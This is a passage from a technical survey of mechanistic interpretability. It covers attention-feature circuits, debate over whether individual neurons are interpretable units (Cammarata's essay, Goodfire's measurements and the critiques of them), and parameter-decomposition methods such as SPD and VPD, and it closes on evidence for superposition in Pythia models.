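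Using this method, Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism they had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is a particular colour, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fitted together, and another group did so if they did not. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' inputs was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The team found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the one in the question. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

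On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team found that heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option could change the model's answer. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The method also explains each attention score separately, but a head's final attention to a position depends on how its score compares with the scores for all the other positions.

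Another approach is to replace the attention layers too. In their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described their early attempts as "always somewhat messy" and suspected that the training was poorly tuned. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits each attention layer into many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Combined with transcoders, these heads gave a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, though the model was too limited to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University later extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. The team's graphs contain nodes for both attention and MLP computation, and for each attention node they list the pairs of features that determine where it attends (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*,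 2026).

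## The case for neurons as the units

The feature circuits in the previous section all depend on a second network that researchers train to imitate part of the model. The imitation is never exact, and whatever it misses goes into error nodes, where a trace has to stop. Neurons avoid both problems because they are part of the model, and researchers can record their activations exactly without training anything. The objection to neurons was that most seemed to make no sense. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that this impression came from poor tools, unlucky early examples and too much attention to weak activations.

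The most widely read version of the argument is Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that first convinced them that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it partly revises his own work, since he co-wrote *Zoom In*. He also has a commercial interest in the answer because he works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability services. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026.

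### Another look at the cat and the car

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, explains how his team reached this conclusion.

The earlier method was to search for an artificial image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. This search can add details the neuron doesn't need. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images and made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked for whatever lowered the neuron's activation most. Fox faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the spray from a fireboat raised the activation,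 while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

Unlike the old description, the new one predicts that V-shaped things other than cats and cars will also activate the neuron, and the fireboat fits this prediction. A list of matching images would still be weaker evidence than Olah and colleagues had for curve detectors, which they could rebuild by hand from their account of how those neurons work.

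The other example matters more for superposition. *Zoom In* showed a car neuron feeding into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. It interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. According to 高, the team traced gradients through this circuit, removed parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including cars seen from the front. The signal then continues to the circuits for classifying both cars and dogs.

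Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. This is a strong objection, because hiding the car there is useful only if something later retrieves it. He also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. If he is right, the founding example of superposition in a real network was an error. Language models could still have superposition, and even researchers who share his doubts differ on where it might occur. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like it in the residual stream.

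### Neurons that grow offshoots

Many neurons do respond to several things. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows during training like a tree branch, with each new thing it detects close to one it already detected. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an example from vision, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the responses to rapeseed and broccoli might think the pairing was arbitrary.

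Under superposition, by contrast, the features that share such a neuron need not be related if the network shares neurons only between features that rarely interfere. A person can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps, so a plausible chain is poor evidence by itself that the features are related. Tracking neurons during training gives stronger evidence. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they came to respond to things related to those they already responded to.

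Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata also changed the architecture, adding later improvements meant to help deep layers learn while keeping the model's size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. He did not see neurons in the small networks combining unrelated things, which the superposition hypothesis would lead us to expect when neurons are scarce.

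An image classifier is a favourable case for treating neurons as the units, though. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and its last layer has 1,024 channels, or about one for each class. A language model has to represent far more than a thousand concepts.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts "poles" instead of whole neurons, because a neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and the two signs can do different jobs. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

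Better tools and newer models may explain some of this difference, but the criteria changed too. Cammarata says the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and steam engines. He regards the figure as a rough indication and included it partly because early readers wanted a number.

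### How much the weak activations matter

Whether neurons look interpretable depends largely on how researchers treat weak activations. Neurons did badly in Bricken and colleagues' blinded ratings, which included weak activations. Ignoring these activations is reasonable only if the model hardly uses them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In this model, each layer also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

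Its neurons are of a type called SwiGLU, which is more complicated than the ReLU neurons of earlier sections. Each neuron reads the residual stream vector $x$ in two directions, a gate direction $g$ and an "up" direction $u$, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The neuron then writes $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ back to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If $g \cdot x$ is 4 and $u \cdot x$ is −3, the activation is about −11.8. If $g \cdot x$ is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.2. Such a neuron has two poles because an open gate lets through either sign of $u \cdot x$.

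The experts that the router chooses for each token have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which for a model with a loss of 2 nats per token would mean a perplexity about 6 per cent higher. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' SAE reconstruction of a single layer increased Pythia-70M's loss by about 15 per cent. The comparison is loose because Pythia-70M is a tiny model, but it shows why supporters of neurons find the smaller increase encouraging. However, an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to the rare behaviour that safety researchers are often looking for.

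The team then asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped its activations by these circuits, calling each group a mode. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

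One objection to Cammarata's essay is that, even when a neuron's meanings are related, a single weight from it to another neuron still stands for several connections. Sorting activations by circuit partly answers this objection, because it can show which of those connections is active on a given text.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

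- **Detection**: given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation**: removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description, token by token, repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This applies to strong activations.
- **Synthesis**: a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

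The detection figure comes from a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron. Telling a Colorado neuron from a neuron for the Rocky Mountains would be harder. The figure can also be high when most of the flagged passages are wrong. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages, it would correctly flag 95 passages in 100,000 and wrongly flag 4,995. The simulation result is better evidence, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and the score depends on what the model does with those predictions.

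### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are good units, circuits built from them should be small. Marks and colleagues had found the opposite on subject-verb agreement, where they needed far more neurons than learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose results the research lab Transluce first released in November 2025, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on the same benchmark. It concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

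Much of the disagreement comes from what each group called a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the hidden units together. This output has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden units themselves. They also traced how the model answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had offered the same kind of evidence for features, but Arora and colleagues obtained it without using a dictionary.

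*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also supports using neurons as the units. It examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, even though the two inputs seem unrelated.

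Automated descriptions can miss this. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of every neuron in that model. On automated measures, these were about as good as a human expert's, but their description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were harder to locate, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

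These results make a neuron's output easier to interpret than its input. A researcher still needs two explanations for why the "John" neuron is active, one for passwords and another for the Gospels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in practical tests that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a search for keywords or similar text.

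### The replies

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

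| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. Google DeepMind trained SAEs for the same model with a target of 10 to 150 active features at each point. The two counts do not correspond to the same accuracy, because using an SAE's reconstruction may raise the loss by more than 2.9 per cent. Even so, a complete account of one prediction in terms of neurons would be very long. Arora and colleagues' circuit can be much smaller, at about 100 neurons, because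 a single behaviour such as verb agreement needs only a small part of what the model computes on a token.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. It adds 512 neurons per layer, all of which they kept, so the model was really using 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or 18 per cent instead of 7.8. When the study ranked all these neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to keep the loss within the limit. The model is still sparse by this count, but less so than the original figure suggests.

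Another reply is that the router may explain much of why neurons inside experts look unusually selective. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

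*The Expert Strikes Back* used classifiers restricted to a few neurons at a time, and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The gap widened as the router used fewer experts. The paper concluded that whole experts, which specialise in tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, are a more effective unit than neurons. If the router does much of the sorting, a complete description of a neuron has to include which tokens reach it.

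The best-known critics responded to Cammarata's essay three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives their views in its summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

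The November measurements are a better answer to Potts than to Hilton. They test a hunch about neurons in ways that could have shown it was wrong, but describing each neuron well is still far from explaining how hundreds of thousands of them produce one prediction. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but recalled that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody has yet seen. A description that fits a neuron's activity on an existing corpus might fail there. Also, neurons exist only in the MLP layers. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, calls MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already but expects researchers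 to need other tools for attention and the residual stream.

### Training models to have readable neurons

If a model's neurons are hard to read, another option is to train a different model, as Olah and colleagues had suggested. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, was an early attempt. Its nonlinear function is

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

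where softmax turns a layer's values into positive numbers that sum to one and gives most of the total to the largest values. In a layer of four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged, and a feature spread evenly over four loses three quarters of its strength. This gives training a reason to put features on single neurons.

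The change made more neurons interpretable, but on its own it made the models perform worse. The researchers recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after the SoLU. This step can enlarge patterns of small activations that the SoLU has shrunk, and they suspected that some superposition returned through it. The change may therefore have made some neurons easier to interpret while making other features harder to find.

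In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead, training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating the stream normally makes no difference to a transformer, but here it would turn weight matrices of mostly zeros into ones with few zeros, which the training does not allow. Individual coordinates of the stream can therefore have meanings too.

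For each of several simple tasks, the team removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the model's first layer, one neuron detected any quotation mark and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string. A person can follow every step of this circuit, which is rarely true of circuits in ordinary models.

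Making the weights sparser reduced what a model of a given size could do. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also reported early results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and linking the two at each layer, so that the sparse model might help explain the ordinary one. But researchers would then be studying an imperfect substitute again, which supporters of neurons hoped to avoid.

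## The case for pieces of the weights as the units

Supporters of neurons want units that belong to the model itself, not to a trained imitation of it. Parameter decomposition has the same aim but uses pieces of the weights as units instead of neurons. It splits the model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on any one input. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first version in early 2025. Several of them then moved to Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, and continued the research there.

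### Mechanisms and representations

Activations are the results of a network's computations, so a dictionary of activations can list what the network represents without explaining how it computes one representation from another. That computation depends on the weights and the nonlinear functions. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares activations to thoughts and weights to the code behind them.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed looking in the weights for mechanisms, the steps of the network's algorithm. A feature would then be any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Suppose a layer applies one linear map to all its inputs. A transcoder can describe this layer with increasingly many, increasingly narrow units, because each addition makes the description of an input sparser. But the layer carries out only one step,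 so a decomposition of its weights should contain one mechanism, however many features pass through.

This definition excludes arbitrary features such as "cat or car", unless the network has machinery for handling cats and cars together. It also avoids the circularity that Elhage and colleagues had admitted in their own definition of a feature. Someone still has to decide what counts as one mechanism, and Braun and colleagues set three criteria for this:

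- **Faithfulness**: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality**: the network needs as few of them as possible to reproduce its output on any input.
- **Simplicity**: each component involves few layers and has a low rank, meaning that it writes in few independent directions.

A list of neurons meets the first criterion exactly, but Braun and colleagues expect it to be needlessly long. A model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to a single vector in the space of all weights. Removing that vector should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

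### The right answer for the pentagon

The toy model of superposition shows what a correct decomposition looks like. With five features in two dimensions, its weight matrix $W$ has five columns, which are the five feature directions. The expected answer is five matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero:

$$W = W_1 e_1^T + W_2 e_2^T + \dots + W_5 e_5^T,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

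In the earlier pentagon example, when only feature 1 is active, the model outputs 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. Deleting the other four columns doesn't change the output, because the other features then receive only the negative bias, which the ReLU turns into zero. Shrinking any or all of those columns, each by any amount, doesn't change it either. The model therefore needs only the first matrix on this input.

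A column can also matter when its own feature is absent. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the model wrongly outputs feature 2. This error depends on the second column, and a faithful decomposition has to reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct outputs.

Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, cannot find this answer because they produce at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two here.

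### From attributions to random ablations

The method that Braun and colleagues introduced, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), repeats three steps during training:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up the components with the largest contributions, and run the network with only those.
3. Adjust the components so that this run matches the original output, all the components together match the original weights, and each one has a low rank.

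On the pentagon model, APD found the five directions almost exactly, but its columns were about 11 per cent too short. APD also needed careful tuning. Each component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components to use at once.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into "subcomponents" of rank one:

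$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T.$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a quantity called causal importance. For every subcomponent, a small trained network predicts a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 that indicates how far the model depends on it for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

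$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount, and one with importance 0.95 may lose up to 5 per cent. Training rewards the altered model for matching the original output and penalises high importance values. A subcomponent should therefore end up with a high value only if the model can't do without it.

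On the pentagon model, SPD recovered the directions and got their lengths right to within about 1 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the toy model. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used five for the feature directions and two for the two-dimensional identity matrix. It did not split the identity matrix into five pieces, one for each feature that passes through.

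APD and SPD disagreed about the network with 50 neurons and 100 sparse features from Braun and colleagues' earlier experiments. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into about 100 components, one for each feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which suggests that the whole matrix is one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, but they didn't know the right answer beforehand. Researchers don't know the answer for a language model either, so they have to rely on indirect tests.

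Christensen and Smith (2025) took the first step towards language models in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They let the network that predicts causal importance look at other tokens, because a word's importance can depend on its context. In a two-layer model trained to do induction, SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. It found one subcomponent in each query matrix, each key matrix and the first value matrix, but 11 in the second value matrix, which has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

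Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP layer, one for each part of Bryant's name, made the model much less likely to predict "basketball" and hardly affected its prediction of "golf". They warned that when the data use only a small part of a model, a decomposition can write new computation into the unused part, and they changed the training to discourage this.

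### Why the ablations have to be adversarial

Random ablations seldom include the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for them. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to find the reductions of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that change the output most. It then trains the decomposition so that the output changes little under these reductions as well as random ones.

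Subcomponents are unimportant only if the model keeps its output when any combination of them is removed, not just when all of them are. One subcomponent might raise a logit by 3 while another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both are important.

The weaker test would even accept a decomposition that has nothing to do with how the model works. For every training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output by itself and label it important for that input only. One last component could make them all sum to the original weights. Each invented component would pass when all the others were off, but turning some of them back on would ruin the output.

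The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains another input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could build an account of the whole model this way, which they cannot do with attribution graphs for single prompts.

VPD also penalizes subcomponents that the model uses often, because a rank-one subcomponent is not always simple enough. It can hold two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs.

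### A small language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 stayed in use. That is fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, which is evidence about how much superposition the model contains. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each token.

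The table compares the model's loss on new text with the loss of the decomposition.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. The equivalent figure for GPT-4, with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million features, was 10 per cent. The comparison favours VPD, which replaced almost the whole model, but the two models differ greatly in size and training.

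Transcoders for the same small model provide a closer comparison. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives. When asked to pick out the one text excerpt that did not activate a given unit, a language model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

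### Attention without heads as the units

The clearest gain is in attention. Kamath and colleagues had used features to explain why heads attend where they do, but the heads remained units in their account. VPD treats attention matrices like any others. Since a layer's heads lie side by side in these matrices, one subcomponent can extend across several heads. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score that head $h$ gives position $j$ when attending from position $i$ is

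$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_d^h)\,(v_d \cdot x_j).$$

Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, $d$ runs over the key subcomponents, and $u^h$ is the part of $u$ that belongs to head $h$. In this model, the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two positions.

One head in the second layer looked like an ordinary previous token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token. In several heads, the pair interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing other query subcomponents made almost no difference. In this model, then, several heads work together to attend to the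 previous token.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches key subcomponents for "it" and "there". It also responds strongly to "is" in phrases like "she is", but usually has no causal importance in those cases because they contain no "it" or "there" to match. The mechanism is rather crude, and sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

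### Small circuits that pass the ordinary tests

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as the nodes. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the circuit, the smallest set of them that preserved this prediction. They searched once with adversarial ablations and once by only removing everything outside the set. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

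| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others reduced at random | Others reduced adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without adversarial ablations | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with adversarial ablations | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six subcomponents is easy to explain. One route carries the subject's gender (female) from "princess" to "lost", and another detects the verb and promotes object pronouns. The same six also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they do nothing to suppress the other routes, which would predict different words. The larger circuit is much more robust, though the adversary still weakens its prediction. Nobody has explained all 150 of its subcomponents.

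A second example gives better evidence that the ordinary test can mislead. In "<u,v>", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's second-layer attention output subcomponents from the original model reduced this to 0.015, so they matter. Yet when the researchers removed them from the circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1. When they used adversarial ablation instead, it fell to 0.021.

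Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the published work on finding circuits has this weakness. Wang and colleagues had found a related problem in GPT-2 small, where their circuit passed most tests but failed a search for the worst case. But the new evidence covers only a few prompts in one small model. An adversary can also combine many tiny contributions from circuits the model is not really using, so an explanation can fail such a test without having left out anything important.

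VPD's own decomposition fails if the adversary searches for long enough. After 20 steps, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, it was 40.2, compared with about 67 when the researchers set all the weight matrices to zero. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

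### Splitting, grouping and scale

Feature splitting is the problem that supporters of parameter decomposition most confidently claim to avoid. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD consistently used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. This counts every subcomponent active at least once in a million tokens, whereas the earlier figure of 9,972 was based on average causal importance. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. These results are good evidence that the size of a VPD decomposition does not depend on an arbitrary choice of capacity, though it could still depend on other training settings.

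Staying within the model's own architecture also makes direct edits possible. The researchers found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, and changed its writing direction so that the model would complete them with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit needed no training. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples still did better, with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited VPD.

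Several problems remain:

- **Grouping**: a mechanism may consist of several subcomponents in different matrices. The current grouping method looks only for subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it could miss the link between the query and key parts of an induction head.
- **Scale and cost**: 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. APD's memory cost could grow with the square of the model's size. Rank-one pieces are much cheaper, but VPD also has to train a network to predict importance and search for damaging ablations.
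- **Interactions**: the graphs estimate from gradients how strongly one subcomponent affects another. They don't describe how subcomponents combine inside a neuron's nonlinear function, so nobody can calculate the output from a graph alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a mechanism is. Rank and frequency of use are stand-ins for one.

### Whether the weights add up

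All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note mainly about unwanted connections between overlapping features, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt that this holds in general. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions of one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, those weights would sum to 4. The shared weight is therefore more like the maximum of the two weights than their sum.

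The same thing happens with three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. The piece that doubles feature $i$ is $2 d_i d_i^T$, where $d_i$ is the unit vector in the feature's direction. The three pieces add up to a matrix that triples every vector in the plane, but the network only needs to double them.

One answer is that doubling is a single mechanism that all the features use, much as SPD kept the identity matrix whole. Olah and colleagues anticipate this answer but find it less natural when features share only some of their weights and need different values, as in their more complicated toy model. They describe the whole note as preliminary.

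The pentagon cannot answer the question because each weight there belongs to one column, and so to one feature, which means no two mechanisms have to share a weight. The language model is a harder test. VPD's subcomponents closely reproduce its weights and often have a recognisable role, which suggests that treating the weights as a sum of subcomponents works well enough for much of one small model. The decomposition fails under longer adversarial searches. This might be because training was imperfect or because mechanisms share weights, and the experiments so far do not distinguish between these explanations.

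## Do trained transformers pack features as the hypothesis says?

Elhage and colleagues could see superposition in their toy models because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs. They ask whether a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and whether it does so in the residual stream, the MLP neurons or both. They also examine how the features are arranged geometrically. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, overlap between features is noise that training minimizes, but related features in real models often point in related directions.

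### Word pairs in the early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for superposition in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ detects a property accurately, a single neuron nearly matches that property. If only larger values of $k$ work, the model may have spread the property over several neurons.

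Researchers expected to find superposition in the way models recognise word pairs. "Social security" is two tokens, and the pair means something that neither word means alone. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. Pairs are also easy to pack because only one can end at each token, so two are never active together. This rules out the worst errors of the pentagon arrangement, which occur when two features are active at once.

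For each of 21 compound words, the team found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from other word pairs containing just one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". No single neuron reliably identified "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else the team observed. The sum works because other phrases that activate one of the three neurons mostly leave the other two inactive.

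The weights gave some support to this interpretation. A neuron that responds to a pair of words but not to either word alone needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This evidence is only suggestive, since a neuron dedicated to a single pair would also need a negative bias.

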